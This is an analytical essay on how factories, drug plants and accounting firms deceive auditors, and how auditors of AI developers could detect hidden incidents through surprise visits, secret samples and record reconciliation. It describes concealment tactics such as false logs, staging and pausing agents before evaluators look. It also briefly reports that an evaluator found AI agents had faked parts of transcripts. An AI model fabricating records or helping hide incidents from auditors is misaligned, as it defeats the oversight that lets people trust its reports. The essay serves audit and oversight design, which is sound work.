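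The firm may also believe the false record. In Malaysia, recruitment agents charged factory workers large fees that the factories' customers prohibited. At one factory, a few Nepali workers said their agency gave them a receipt for 10,000 rupees, the legal limit in Nepal, when they had paid at least nine times as much. At two others, nearly all the Bangladeshi workers interviewed said agents had made them state on camera that they had paid nothing in Bangladesh. The owner of those two factories had asked for such videos to check that nobody was charging its workers, so it could have given them to an auditor in good faith.

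A factory can also learn from an audit what to hide. An Indonesian worker at another Malaysian factory said that her pay slips used to list deductions for a recruitment debt. After an audit, she said, the deductions disappeared from the slips and workers had to pay the recruitment agents directly. The new slips left out the debt but correctly recorded the wages paid, so they would have matched the factory's bank payments if an auditor had compared them. The factory denied deducting such debts from wages.

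These accounts come from workers, and outsiders cannot check them because Transparentem published no names of workers or factories. Three Indian manufacturing groups and one factory each in Myanmar and Malaysia explicitly denied deceiving auditors. Workers at a Malaysian factory said they had keys to the lockers holding their passports but could not freely use them. A local organisation hired by one of the buyers found no evidence of deception there, and the manufacturer said that workers could get their passports at any time.

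Transparentem's findings led buyers to order new audits of all the Myanmar factories. None of those audits found a worker under 18, although one company said that a section of one factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. These results could mean that the factories stopped using young workers after the allegations, or that they sent them home again for the day of the audit.

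### Missing an abuse that nobody hid

An audit can pass a dangerous factory even if nobody deceives the auditor. Human Rights Watch cites Ali Enterprises in Pakistan, where a fire killed hundreds of people in 2012, and Rana Plaza in Bangladesh, which collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people according to Riles. Auditors had visited factories at both sites. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network, lists Ali Enterprises as a case of negligence by audit schemes, which is a different failing from deception. An auditor whose checklist covers wages and hours may never examine a building's columns, so the owner doesn't need to hide cracks in them.

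The gap is even larger for sexual harassment. ELEVATE surveyed workers by phone app in Bangladesh, and 30 per cent said they had witnessed or experienced it. Its audits in the same period reported inhumane treatment of any kind, including harassment, at a rate of 0.18 per cent. In India the figures were 28 and 0.8 per cent. The comparison is rough because the surveys counted workers and the audits counted cases or factories, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap. ELEVATE says that social audits are not designed to detect forced labour or harassment. Some managers surely told workers to keep quiet, but many victims would not describe harassment to a stranger in the manager's office even if nobody had coached them.

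Disasters and survey gaps of this kind should therefore count toward estimates of how much audits miss, but not of how often factories lie.

### What the numbers can support

The 45 per cent figure includes some unreliable audits that involved no deception and misses some apparently reliable ones that did. Let *u* be the share of unreliable audits in which the factory was deceiving the auditor, and *r* the share of apparently reliable ones in which it successfully did so. The true rate of deception in the sample is 0.45*u* + 0.55*r*. That is about 18 per cent if *u* is one third and *r* is 5 per cent, and about 52 per cent if *u* is 90 per cent and *r* is 20 per cent. These values are only illustrations, and the range is wide because no published figure establishes either *u* or *r*.

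Deeper investigations suggest that *r* is not negligible. An auditing expert told Human Rights Watch about one that found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers at an Asian manufacturer. It took 100 staff days and covered several factories and dormitories, with off-site interviews and forensic work. The expert said such investigations are rare and happen when a scandal reaches the front pages or the United States threatens to ban imports. Because companies order them where they already suspect a problem, they cannot show how much an ordinary audit misses at an ordinary factory.

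The sample is also limited to factories that brands had chosen to audit. Kuruvilla notes that some suppliers avoid audits by subcontracting work to workshops that the brands do not inspect. Those workshops may well be worse. The figures count audits rather than factories, so a factory audited six times in the period could appear six times. Because the researchers promised confidentiality, outsiders cannot easily check how the auditors reached their judgements.

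Transparentem's sites are even less representative, because it investigates places where it expects to find abuse. It warns readers not to assume that every factory in a country has a problem it documents. Human Rights Watch likewise relied on auditors willing to talk about their own industry's faults.

Even so, a large auditing company's records, a monitoring group's count of fake payrolls, and interviews with auditors and workers all indicate that deception is an ordinary part of factory auditing in the main exporting countries. The rate there is far more likely to be tens of per cent than a few per cent. The evidence does not support a more exact number, and most of it concerns announced audits, which Kuruvilla says make falsification easy.

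### From factories to AI developers

The 45 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI developer will deceive its auditor. A firm conceals something only if it has something to conceal and thinks concealment worthwhile. Many factories have something to conceal because brands demand both low prices and short working hours, and a supplier often cannot deliver both. AI developers probably do too, since their agents regularly do things that nobody intended and the companies are racing one another to release new models. The evidence from factories is little help in predicting whether developers would choose to hide an incident.

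There are also far fewer AI developers than factories. If six developers each had one audit a year, a decade would produce 60 audits, compared with more than 40,000 in the Cornell data. Sixty audits would be too few to calculate a reliable rate of deception, especially as the auditors would miss some of it. Having fewer firms does allow much more effort on each one. Human Rights Watch cites a study of one large supplier whose audits cost between $645 and $3,700 each. The cheapest level of AI audit, at an estimated $300,000, would cost about 80 times as much as the most expensive of those. Inquiries of 100 staff days, which are exceptional for factories, could be routine for AI developers.

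There are too few AI developers to support a consulting trade like the one that has grown up around Chinese factories, but they would have little need for one. Factories buy software to invent workers because their managers can't write it. An AI company's own staff could produce a consistent set of false logs, and its models could draft the matching incident reviews. Digital records also make staging easier. A developer can pause a troublesome group of agents with a command and restart it when the auditor leaves, whereas a factory has to find somewhere to hide its under-age workers.

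Factory workers and AI company employees have different reasons to stay silent. Garment workers told Transparentem that they lied to protect their jobs, and one in Myanmar explained that factories that fail "won't get orders, so the workers lie for that". AI researchers can usually find another well-paid job, but many own shares in their company, and a damaging audit could cost them far more than a month's wages. Investigators would also find it harder to reach them, because fewer people would know what had happened. Many people on a factory floor may notice when teenagers leave before an audit, whereas perhaps a dozen engineers would know about a particular incident at an AI company, and their employer could guess which of them had talked.

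Factories and AI developers differ most in the penalty for failing an audit. A factory that fails may lose its largest customer, which gives it a strong reason to cheat even over minor violations. SLCP argues that brands would get more honest records if they helped suppliers fix problems instead of dropping them at the first bad result. An AI developer has no single buyer who can close it down, and the fines under the Illinois law are small compared with its revenue. But factory audits usually stay private, while developers covered by the Illinois law will have to publish theirs in redacted form. A developer might fear a delayed product or a lost government contract much more than the fine. The factory evidence suggests that auditors would see more honest incident lists if developers faced far worse consequences for hiding an incident than for having one.

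Some of these methods of deception should carry over to AI audits with little change. A developer that has the same auditor every year can learn which records the auditor reads, as the Malaysian factory apparently did with its pay slips, and move sensitive material elsewhere. A developer may also pass on false records without knowing it, as firms could with the recruiters' false receipts. METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked small parts of some transcripts. An incident report that a developer files with a state government has the same weakness as the Indian insurance records, because the state's copy can prove what the developer said on a given date but is no evidence that the account was true.

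## Do unannounced visits find more?

Most of the factory evidence comes from announced audits, so it doesn't show how much more auditors would have found without giving warning. Surprise visits to Indian drug plants have exposed staging and last-minute forgery, but nobody has published a good measurement of how much difference surprise makes.

### What notice saves a dishonest firm

Suppose staging costs a firm 10 units a day in overtime, lost output and the trouble of keeping people out of sight. If the firm knows the dates of a five-day audit, it pays 50. If the audit may fall on any of 250 working days, the firm has to stage every day to be safe, which costs 2,500. Many firms would pay 50 to pass an audit but not 2,500. For some of them, obeying the rules all year would cost less than staging every day.

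Advance notice makes staging cheaper, but it doesn't change the cost of a false ledger. If a trusted clerk can keep one for 400 a year, the firm pays 400 whether or not it knows the audit date. Where a ledger could hide the same thing as staging, the firm will switch to the ledger once staging costs more than 400, which happens when the audit could fall on any of more than 40 days. Widening the window further doesn't raise the firm's costs. The switch still helps the auditor a little, because a ledger kept all year has to agree with a year of other records. A ledger also can't replace every kind of staging. For example, it can't hide a locked fire door from someone who tries the handle.

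The figure of 2,500 also assumes that the firm can't begin staging once the auditor has arrived. If it can, it will wait until then, and the figure will be 50 again. At Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia, guards at the gate warned staff underground that inspectors were coming. A surprise visit therefore exposes only what the auditor reaches before the firm can change it. A clerk can remove a page from a file while the auditor signs in, whereas clearing teenagers out of a workshop may take half an hour.

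### Random or predictable inspection

Economists who have studied when an inspector should keep the timing or target of a check secret do not always recommend secrecy. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considered police who want drivers to slow down. In an invented example, drivers gain 10 from speeding on any mile of a 100-mile road, but pay a fine of 100 if the police are watching that mile. If the police can watch only five miles and keep them secret, the expected fine is 5 per mile, so drivers speed everywhere. If the police announce the five miles, drivers slow down there. If the police can watch 20 miles, secrecy works better, because the expected fine rises to 20 per mile and drivers slow down on the whole road.

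An inspector with very few resources can therefore get more compliance by announcing what it will check. But police who see drivers comply at an announced spot learn nothing about the rest of the road. An auditor looking for concealed records also wants to know about what it didn't announce, so Lazear's argument for announcing is weaker for the auditor than for the police.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models when a regulator should inspect a firm that profits from its reputation for quality. The firm's quality can rise or fall at any time, and effort that outsiders can't see makes high quality more likely. The regulator pays for each inspection, learns the firm's true quality at that moment and publishes it. If the regulator announces the dates, the firm has a strong reason to make an effort just before each inspection and little reason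 just after. The cheapest way to keep the firm making an effort is to have the same chance of inspection every day, however long ago the last one was.

If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random visit may come a week after the previous one, when there is little new to learn. Where both aims matter, Varas and colleagues found that the best policy combines fixed dates with random visits. After an inspection, a firm is not inspected again for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms at once and then picks from the rest at random.

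Purely random timing can also leave an auditor who must report every year with no visit to report on. If a firm has a 1 in 250 chance of a visit each working day, it will receive one visit a year on average, but it has a 37 per cent chance of receiving none in a given year. Adding random visits to a scheduled annual audit avoids this.

In the model, inspections always reveal the truth. The firm can prepare for a visit by improving its quality, but it can't forge anything. The argument for random timing therefore applies to staging and to neglect between visits. A firm with a second, false set of records would pass an inspection on any day if the inspector relied on them. Inspections in the model also reveal only the firm's present state. An auditor with a full year of reliable logs can learn in December what happened in March, so the timing of the visit matters less when the surviving records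 are better.

### Surprise inspections of Indian drug plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects plants in the US and abroad that make medicines for the American market. It has nearly always arrived unannounced at American plants, but CIDRAP, a health research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that foreign plants generally had up to 12 weeks' notice. Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, lists practical reasons for the notice: visas, translators, staff safety, cost, and the need to have the right records and people available. The plants also helped to arrange the investigators' travel. The journalist Eban (2019), drawing on about 20,000 internal FDA documents, describes hotel staff in India passing the investigators' itineraries to drug companies, whose executives shared them in a WhatsApp group.

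In January 2014 the FDA began cutting its notice of inspections in India to one business day or less, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Eban describes the first visit, to a plant owned by Ranbaxy, a company that had pleaded guilty the year before to felonies over falsified drug data. The FDA had planned to arrive on a Monday, but the official in charge feared a leak and moved the visit to Sunday. In the quality-control laboratory, two investigators found dozens of workers backdating forms for training, cleaning and laboratory tests, and a notebook listing the documents they still had to forge. The investigators might well have seen a complete set of forms if they had come on Monday.

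At another plant, the paperwork for sterility tests was in perfect order, but the samples did not exist. The results would have been false whenever investigators visited, and they found that the samples were missing by looking for them as well as the paperwork. However, a plant with several weeks' notice could have put some samples on the shelves.

Eban reports that the rate of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious grade, Official Action Indicated, rose by almost 60 per cent under the programme. She doesn't give the starting rate or the number of inspections, which we would need to judge whether the rise could be due to chance. If the rate rose from 10 serious results in 100 inspections to 16 in the next 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. A rise from 20 to 32 per cent in two groups of 200 would be much less likely to occur by chance. The FDA may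 also have chosen plants it already suspected, as it surely did with Ranbaxy. The Sunday visit is better evidence than the percentage, because the investigators watched the workers preparing the false records.

The FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. Eban found that it gave no explanation at the time, but it later told GAO that it had lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for evaluating the results, and needed to analyse the data it had collected. It did stop involving plants in the investigators' travel arrangements. For years afterwards, the FDA could not have properly compared announced and unannounced inspections. GAO found in 2019 that the FDA did not systematically track which foreign inspections were unannounced. The FDA added a field for this to its database in June 2020, but the next month it began announcing every inspection because of the pandemic.

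A new pilot started in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. According to NSF (2025), a certification and consulting organisation, 94 of the 114 pilot inspections in India and 16 of the 28 in China up to May 2024 were unannounced. The other 20 in India make a very small comparison group. If three of them had received the most serious grade, the true rate for such inspections could plausibly be anything from 3 to 38 per cent. The FDA gave GAO an evaluation of the first phase dated April 2023, but Sweeney said in October 2025 that the pilot was about 61 per cent complete and its evaluation was still in progress.

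In May 2025, without waiting for the result, the FDA announced that it would use surprise inspections more widely abroad. It said that it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often at foreign plants as at American ones, even though the foreign plants had warning. Notice therefore does not let a plant hide everything, but this comparison can't show how much notice helps plants hide, because the two groups differ in many other ways. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that 87 per cent of the agency's inspections in India were unannounced in the latest fiscal year, up from 47 per cent the year before.

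The share of inspections in India with serious findings has not steadily risen or fallen as surprise visits have spread. Financial Express' *US FDA scrutiny threatens growth prospects of Indian drugmakers* cites a ratings agency's figures, in which about 23 per cent of inspections received the most serious grade in 2014, 11 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in October 2026. An Indian industry association, quoted in Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers notch cleaner USFDA inspections as global outcomes worsen*, says the share fell from 12 per cent in 2015 to 8 per cent in 2025. The two series probably count different inspections, since a drop from 23 per cent in 2014 to 12 per cent in 2015 would be unusually large.

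Even a consistent series would be hard to interpret. Surprise visits should find more faults at first, because plants have not yet adjusted. The number should then fall if the visits persuade plants to follow the rules all year, but it would also fall if dishonest plants replaced last-minute forgery with better false records. The industry association may be right to credit the improvement to a "ready at all times" attitude, but counts of findings alone can't show that.

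### Hospitals and food factories

The Joint Commission, a private body, accredits American hospitals through unannounced visits. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, used these visits to test whether hospitals behave differently while inspectors are present. Across 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, they compared about 245,000 admissions of Medicare patients, most of them elderly, during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after.

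Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in other weeks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one death in 830 admissions. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22, so the true gap could be close to zero. The gap was larger in major teaching hospitals. The hospitals did not choose the inspection weeks, which makes the comparison close to an experiment.

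The study suggests that even a surprise visit changes what inspectors see, though it did not compare announced with unannounced visits or count faults. The hospitals apparently took more care once the inspectors had arrived, and the effect disappeared when the inspectors left. Staff may have done this without meaning to deceive anyone. An auditor who arrives unannounced and stays for a week should therefore give more weight to what happened on the first morning, and to records from the weeks before the visit, than to anything staff do on the fourth day.

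The main evidence that surprise makes little difference comes from food factories. BRC, which runs a food-safety standard that many retailers require of their suppliers, surveyed sites that had chosen unannounced audits. According to a member of an online forum for food-safety professionals, who summarised the resulting white paper, auditors typically found similar faults in announced and unannounced audits, and 85 per cent of respondents said the unannounced audit had not affected their approach to food safety.

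The survey covered 283 sites, about a quarter of those that had volunteered for the unannounced scheme. Most joined the scheme because a customer required it, but a factory with something to hide could look for another customer or keep its announced audits. The forum member inferred that none of the 283 had a fault more serious than "minor", and suspected that most already held high grades. Unannounced visits can't expose concealment at sites that conceal nothing, so similar results are likely in this group even if such visits work very well elsewhere.

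The three bodies of evidence are compatible because they cover different situations. Drug investigators went to plants with strong reasons to forge records and caught some doing so. The food survey covered mostly good sites that had agreed to surprise visits. The hospital study measured care after inspectors arrived, whether or not anyone was hiding anything. AI developers that volunteer for spot checks would resemble the food sites, so clean results from them would be weak evidence about developers that refused.

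### Keeping the sample secret

An auditor may also lose the benefit of surprise by letting the firm learn what it will examine. This happened to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates American auditors. The Board inspects the large accounting firms every year, so they always know an inspection is coming. But it reviews only a small part of each firm's audits, and the firm isn't supposed to know which ones until shortly beforehand.

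Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the board's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect. A former board employee brought some of the information when he joined KPMG, and more came from contacts still at the board. KPMG staff went back over the listed audits and altered some of the paperwork before the inspectors saw it. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges over the scheme and over cheating on training exams. The scheme came to light after a KPMG partner was told about an inspection in advance and reported the tip internally.

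The leak was valuable because correcting the few audits on the list was manageable, while correcting every audit would have been far too expensive. The same applies to an AI developer. Suppose its systems raised 5,000 alerts in a year, and ten of them concern incidents that it wants to hide. An auditor selects 200 alerts at random and traces each one through the repair records and the incident log. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is about 34 per cent, rising to about 89 per cent with a sample of 1,000. If the developer sees the list of selected alerts first, the chance of catching it may drop to almost nothing, because on average it would have to doctor the records for fewer than one of the 200.

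The auditor should therefore choose the sample after the developer has handed over the full list of alerts, and collect the matching records immediately. A two-day delay between request and delivery gives the developer the same opportunity to conceal records as leaking the sample in advance would.

In the KPMG case, prosecutors said that one of the people leaking from the board wanted a job at the firm. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators wait before joining a competitor of the developer they assessed, which protects the developer's trade secrets. To protect the auditor's secrets, the waiting period would also have to cover jobs at the assessed developer. American law already imposes a one-year wait of this kind on certain senior bank examiners. A waiting period would not stop a current employee from leaking, so as few people as possible should know the sample in advance.

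### Spot checks at an AI developer

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators are more likely to see normal working conditions in a random spot check than in a visit the developer has prepared for. They add that a spot check can test whether the conclusions of a planned assessment still hold months later, and that the possibility of one gives the developer a reason to maintain good practices all year. They cite nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and British food hygiene as fields where surprise inspection is standard.

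Some AI safety practices fit the cost model closely. A developer could pause its riskiest agents for a five-day audit and lose only a week of their work. Pausing them all year would mean giving up the research it built them for while its competitors carried on. Similarly, a developer could cheaply add staff to review alerts for a week, but keeping them all year would be expensive. During an unannounced visit, an evaluator could ask how many alerts are waiting, who is on duty and how long the oldest alert has gone unread.

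But an AI developer can react much faster than a factory. If a receptionist calls upstairs, an engineer could pause the agents or change a model's settings before the evaluators start work. To benefit from surprise, evaluators need to see the relevant systems before anyone knows they are looking. One solution is to give them read-only access to the monitoring records and let them save a copy an hour before they arrive, on a day of their choice. The developer would have to agree not to watch their accounts for early warning, or to let only a small security team do so.

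The need to vet evaluators is the easiest practical objection to answer, because a developer can approve a pool of them months ahead without knowing which of them will come. Charnock and colleagues note that states must also consent to each international nuclear inspector's appointment.

Security during the visit is a harder problem. A developer can't admit a stranger just for claiming to be an auditor, and an intruder might exploit any routine for letting in unexpected visitors. The developer needs a quick way to check identities, a locked room, laptops that it controls, and someone on call to escort the visitors. European Central Bank inspectors already work in secured offices with read-only access to a bank's systems. An AI developer could keep such a room ready all year at a small cost compared with its other security spending. The escort is the weak point because they learn of the visit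 first.

An evaluator looking for a missing incident mostly needs alerts, code history, messages and bills, and can read all of these while a training run continues. Interrupting a large run, which Charnock and colleagues also worry about, could be expensive. If a run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a one-day pause would waste $4.8 million of computing, 16 times the lowest estimate for an entire AI audit. Contracts could reserve pauses for planned visits, so that a developer couldn't use a training run as a reason to turn evaluators away.

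Surprise also adds little when the developer could not easily have prepared, as with the flaws METR found in Anthropic's monitoring software. Spot checks are worthwhile for things a developer can change within hours, such as staffing, model settings and the permissions it gives its agents.

A developer will be tempted to call an unannounced visit inconvenient if it comes at a bad time for an inspection. The FDA can take regulatory action against a company that delays, limits or refuses a drug inspection. Evaluators of AI developers have no such power, and Charnock and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to accept unannounced visits voluntarily. A contract could at least require the evaluator to publish every refusal and the length of every delay. One refusal might be innocent, but refusing four visits out of five would be stronger evidence that the developer is avoiding scrutiny.

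### Windows, secret samples and resident teams

Other arrangements keep some of the value of surprise and cause less disruption. The table applies the invented figure of 10 units a day to each.

| Arrangement | Cost of staging | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Five-day visit on a known date | 50 | Change anything for the week |
| One visit within an agreed window of 60 working days | 600 | Keep a false log; relax after the visit |
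| One visit on any of 250 working days | 2,500 | Keep a false log; react between the arrival and the first look |
| Known date with a secret sample | 50 | Stage the week's practices; doctor every record that it needs to hide |
| Team permanently on site | 2,500 | Use systems and channels that the team does not watch |

A window of dates is the easiest to arrange, because the developer can keep an escort and a room available for a limited period. In a 60-day window, though, a developer that has had no visit by the end of day 59 knows the evaluator will come on day 60, and one visited on day 3 can relax for the remaining 57 days. A constant small chance of a visit each day, continuing after the first visit, removes both problems. Some windows will then pass without a visit, so the agreement has to allow for that.

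With a secret sample, the auditor conceals which records it will check instead of when it will visit. This suits the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, since developers will normally know the dates. It is also better than an unannounced visit for detecting omitted records, provided that the auditor samples from alerts, bills or other traces instead of the developer's own list of incidents. Developers could still change their live practices for a known date, but a few short random visits during the year would check those at modest expense.

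Assessments triggered by an event, such as a serious incident, are nearly useless on their own for finding concealed incidents. The developer usually has to tell the evaluators that the event has happened, and a developer that wants to hide it will not tell them. These assessments are attractive because they send evaluators where the risk is.

Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence to any kind of visit, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They cite precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, bank examiners work permanently inside the largest American banks, and a slaughterhouse may not operate without a federal inspector present. With a resident team, the company has no arrival date to prepare for. The team also learns how the company normally works, so it may notice that a weekly safety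 meeting has quietly stopped or that a group of agents has disappeared from the dashboard.

A permanent presence costs more, and qualified evaluators are scarce. Over time, the resident team may also come to see its hosts as colleagues and give them the benefit of the doubt. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff from the evaluation organisation who are not based at the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers could also choose a random sample of records and send the list to the resident team on the morning of the check, so that no one at the developer would know in advance which records the team would open.

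## How can documents show that another set exists?

Even an unpredictable random sample won't reveal omitted records if the auditor draws it from a list that leaves them out. Financial auditors compare records in two directions. To check that recorded sales took place, they pick entries from the ledger and look for the invoice, dispatch note and customer's order behind each one. To check that the ledger includes every sale, they pick orders and see whether each one reached the ledger. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, calls these tests of occurrence and completeness.

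Practising accountants sometimes test in the wrong direction. In its reviews of audit firms, ACCA has commonly found that firms draw samples of sales from ledger reports, and it suggests drawing them from sales orders or till rolls instead.

An auditor can also test for completeness by looking where someone might have misfiled a missing item. To find machines missing from a firm's register, an auditor can check the repairs account for purchases recorded as repairs. At an AI developer, the auditor could check routine maintenance tickets for incidents recorded as maintenance.

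The auditor also needs to check the starting records, because a developer can delete an alert before handing the rest over. Many systems number their entries in sequence, so the auditor can look for gaps. Gaps also appear when nobody has deleted anything, since software often uses up a number when someone abandons a form. A missing alert number deserves more attention if an engineer hurriedly repaired the same system within the hour.

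### How many altered records a sample will catch

Sampling from the firm's own records is still useful for finding false entries. Suppose a developer has 500 reviews of alerts on file and has altered ten of them. An auditor picks 60 at random, leaving 440 outside the sample. The chance that all ten altered records are among those 440 is

440/500 × 439/499 × … × 431/491 ≈ 0.28

The sample therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of including at least one altered record. A sample of 130 would raise this to 95 per cent. If the developer altered only one record, though, a sample of 60 would have a 12 per cent chance of including it.

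An auditor may fail to recognise an altered record even when the sample includes it. If the auditor recognises only half of the altered records in the sample, the chance of catching at least one falls from 72 to about 46 per cent.

### Reconciling a factory's records

Auditors can recognise false entries by reconciliation, which means comparing two records that different people or systems made of the same events. It works best when the records serve different purposes, because someone who falsifies one may not think to change the other.

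In an invented example, a shirt factory's payroll shows 100 sewing workers doing 160 hours each in June, or 16,000 hours in total. Delivery notes show that 30,000 shirts left the factory that month. The factory's own price calculations allow 0.7 hours of sewing per shirt, or 21,000 hours for that many shirts. The payroll is 5,000 hours short, equivalent to 50 hours of unrecorded overtime for each worker.

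There may be an innocent explanation. The factory may have shipped shirts it sewed in May, or its workers may be faster than assumed in the price calculations. It may also have sent some of the sewing to another workshop, which would explain the hours but might break a different rule. Auditors can test these explanations against stock counts and daily production sheets. The mechanic's repair book may settle the question, because mechanics record repairs to keep track of spare parts and have no reason to think about wages. If the book shows repairs to running machines on three Sundays when the payroll lists nobody as working, the manager has to explain who was running them.

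### Reconciling an AI developer's records

To check an AI developer's incident list, the auditor can start with the alerts sent to on-call engineers, preferably using the paging company's copy. One fault may set off 30 alerts, so the auditor first groups those that concern the same system at about the same time. Most groups will be false alarms, so the auditor keeps only those that led to a repair, an urgent meeting or a change in an agent's permissions, and checks each against the developer's own definition of an incident. Any that meet it should be on the list.

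Declared training runs need a different comparison. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could one day check whether developers are keeping promises to limit the pace of their work. An undeclared run could break such a promise.

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 AI chips for 90 days, which gives it 43.2 million chip-hours. It attributes 25 million to declared training runs, 9 million to serving customers and 4 million to idle time. The remaining 5.2 million would be enough to run 10,000 chips for about three weeks. The auditor can then compare the cluster schedule, which records who booked the chips and when, with the cloud provider's bill.

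Electricity records may show that chips the developer called idle were busy, because busy chips draw much more power. At one kilowatt each, 10,000 busy chips use 10 megawatts, and the owner of the data centre will have meter readings. But the readings can't show whether the chips were used for a secret training run, a surge in customers or a thousand small experiments. If the developer's figures are accurate only to within 2 per cent, a run of up to about 860,000 chip-hours could fall within the margin of error. A run on chips rented from a second provider would not appear in the first provider's bill, so the auditor should also check the developer's payments for suppliers that nobody mentioned.

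### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Reconciliation can also give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. In the example of the 40 incidents, suppose the auditor compiles an independent list of 30 from alerts and code repairs, and 20 of them are on the official list. The developer has then left out at least ten incidents, which brings the known total to 50.

To estimate the full total, the auditor can use a method that ecologists use to count fish. The official list contains 20 of the 30 incidents on the independent list, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all incidents, the total is

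40 × 30 / 20 = 60

About ten incidents would then be on neither list. With lists this short, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This is often untrue of real lists, because a dramatic incident is more likely both to set off alarms and to be written up. If another 40 incidents set off no alarm and were never logged, the true total would be 100, but the calculation would still give 60. A developer that deletes an incident's alerts along with its log entry causes the same error deliberately, so the estimate is likely to be too low where concealment has been thorough.

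The estimate can also be too high. If the official list came mostly from the security team and the alerts mostly from research servers, the lists might share only five incidents, and the formula would give 240. Careless matching also raises the estimate. An auditor who misses that five pairs of entries describe the same incidents will count an overlap of 15 and estimate 80. A third list, perhaps compiled from calendar invitations to incident reviews, helps reveal such problems, because each pair of lists should give a similar total.

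### Dates and version history

A document's file often records when someone created it and what they later changed. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, guidance on fraud from Australia's standard-setter for auditors, lists signs that a document may not be authentic, including an edit after the document was supposedly final, duplicated serial numbers, missing information, and a style unlike that of similar documents from the same source. The guidance requires auditors to follow up the signs they notice, but not to search for them. An auditor looking for concealed records should search for them deliberately. The guidance is the Australian counterpart of an international standard, whose revised version applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the international standard-setter (IAASB, 2025).

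Suppose the reviews of the 40 incidents carry dates spread over a year, but the file system gives 35 of them creation dates in the two weeks after the auditor booked the visit. The developer may have forged those reviews, much as workers at the Indian drug plant backdated their forms, or its staff may have copied genuine notes into a neater template for the auditor. Moving to a new document system can also give thousands of old files the same creation date. The auditor can ask for the original notes or search the company's chat for links to the reviews. A message from March that links to a review is good evidence that some version of it existed in March.

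Software engineers usually keep their code in a system that stores every change with its date. The engineer's computer normally supplies that date, and engineers often rewrite recent history for harmless reasons, so the date alone proves little. The service that hosts the code may separately record when each change arrived. A fix dated 10 March that reached the host on 2 June needs an explanation. Tamper-evident logs make rewritten history much easier to detect, but a developer has to set them up beforehand.

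Auditors lose most of this evidence if they accept printouts or exported copies. A PDF made on the day of the visit will typically carry that day's date, however old the text is. Auditors should ask for the original files or, better, read-only access to the system that holds them.

### Suspicious patterns in numbers

Invented data can differ from real data in ways that show up only across many entries. Every one of these patterns also has innocent causes:

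| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Values bunched just under a limit | Someone may have lowered failing values just enough to pass, as with pollution readings in the Indian state of Gujarat | People working to a deadline tend to finish just before it |
| Too little variation | People who invent data tend to avoid extremes | A team can handle only a fixed number of cases a week |
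| Copied entries | Copying is quicker than inventing | Staff use a template, or the same fault recurs |
| Odd digit patterns | People favour certain digits when they make up numbers | Staff round times to the nearest five minutes |

For example, if unrelated alerts average 16 a week, the weekly count will typically vary by about four, the square root of 16. In a year, a few weeks should have fewer than ten alerts and a few should have more than 22. A log with 15, 16 or 17 alerts in every week of the year would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

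Digit tests are easier to misuse. In many collections of numbers that range from tens to millions, such as invoice amounts, about 30 per cent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with a 9. There is no reason to expect this pattern in response times between 10 and 60 minutes. The last digits of precise measurements should be about equally common, but in a short list they can be uneven by chance. In an honest list of 40 response times, each last digit should appear about four times, but the chance that some digit appears at least eight times is more than one in three.

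These tests are therefore most useful for choosing which records to reconcile. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests on honest data, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false alarm.

### The two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

Investigators compared records and found a second set at Upper Big Branch, the West Virginia coal mine where guards warned staff about inspectors. They found it only after an explosion on 5 April 2010 killed 29 miners in the worst American coal mine disaster for 40 years. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, by Page, Watkins and colleagues, describes the investigation by the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal inspectorate.

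The law required the mine to look for hazards before and during each shift and record them in an examination book, which inspectors and miners could read. Foremen also wrote production and maintenance reports for the mine's managers. Investigators compared the two and found hazards in the internal reports that were missing from the examination book. For example, a foreman on the evening shift of 2 March reported stopping work to clear methane, an explosive gas, after it had reached 1.5 per cent. A maintenance report from the day before showed that the coal-cutting machine had run with water sprays missing from both of its drums. The sprays cool hot metal and push methane away from the cutters, and investigators concluded that missing sprays contributed to the explosion.

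The internal reports were candid because managers wanted to know why coal production had stopped. A foreman who lost an hour to bad air had to explain why. The examination book was not used to explain lost production, and miners told MSHA that managers pressured them not to record hazards in it.

Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books* reports that MSHA's coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, said at a June 2011 briefing that a mine could legally keep more than one book, as long as hazards appeared in the official one. Similarly, an AI developer's engineers will naturally keep notes and chats that never reach the incident log, and this is suspicious only when the log omits something that belongs in it.

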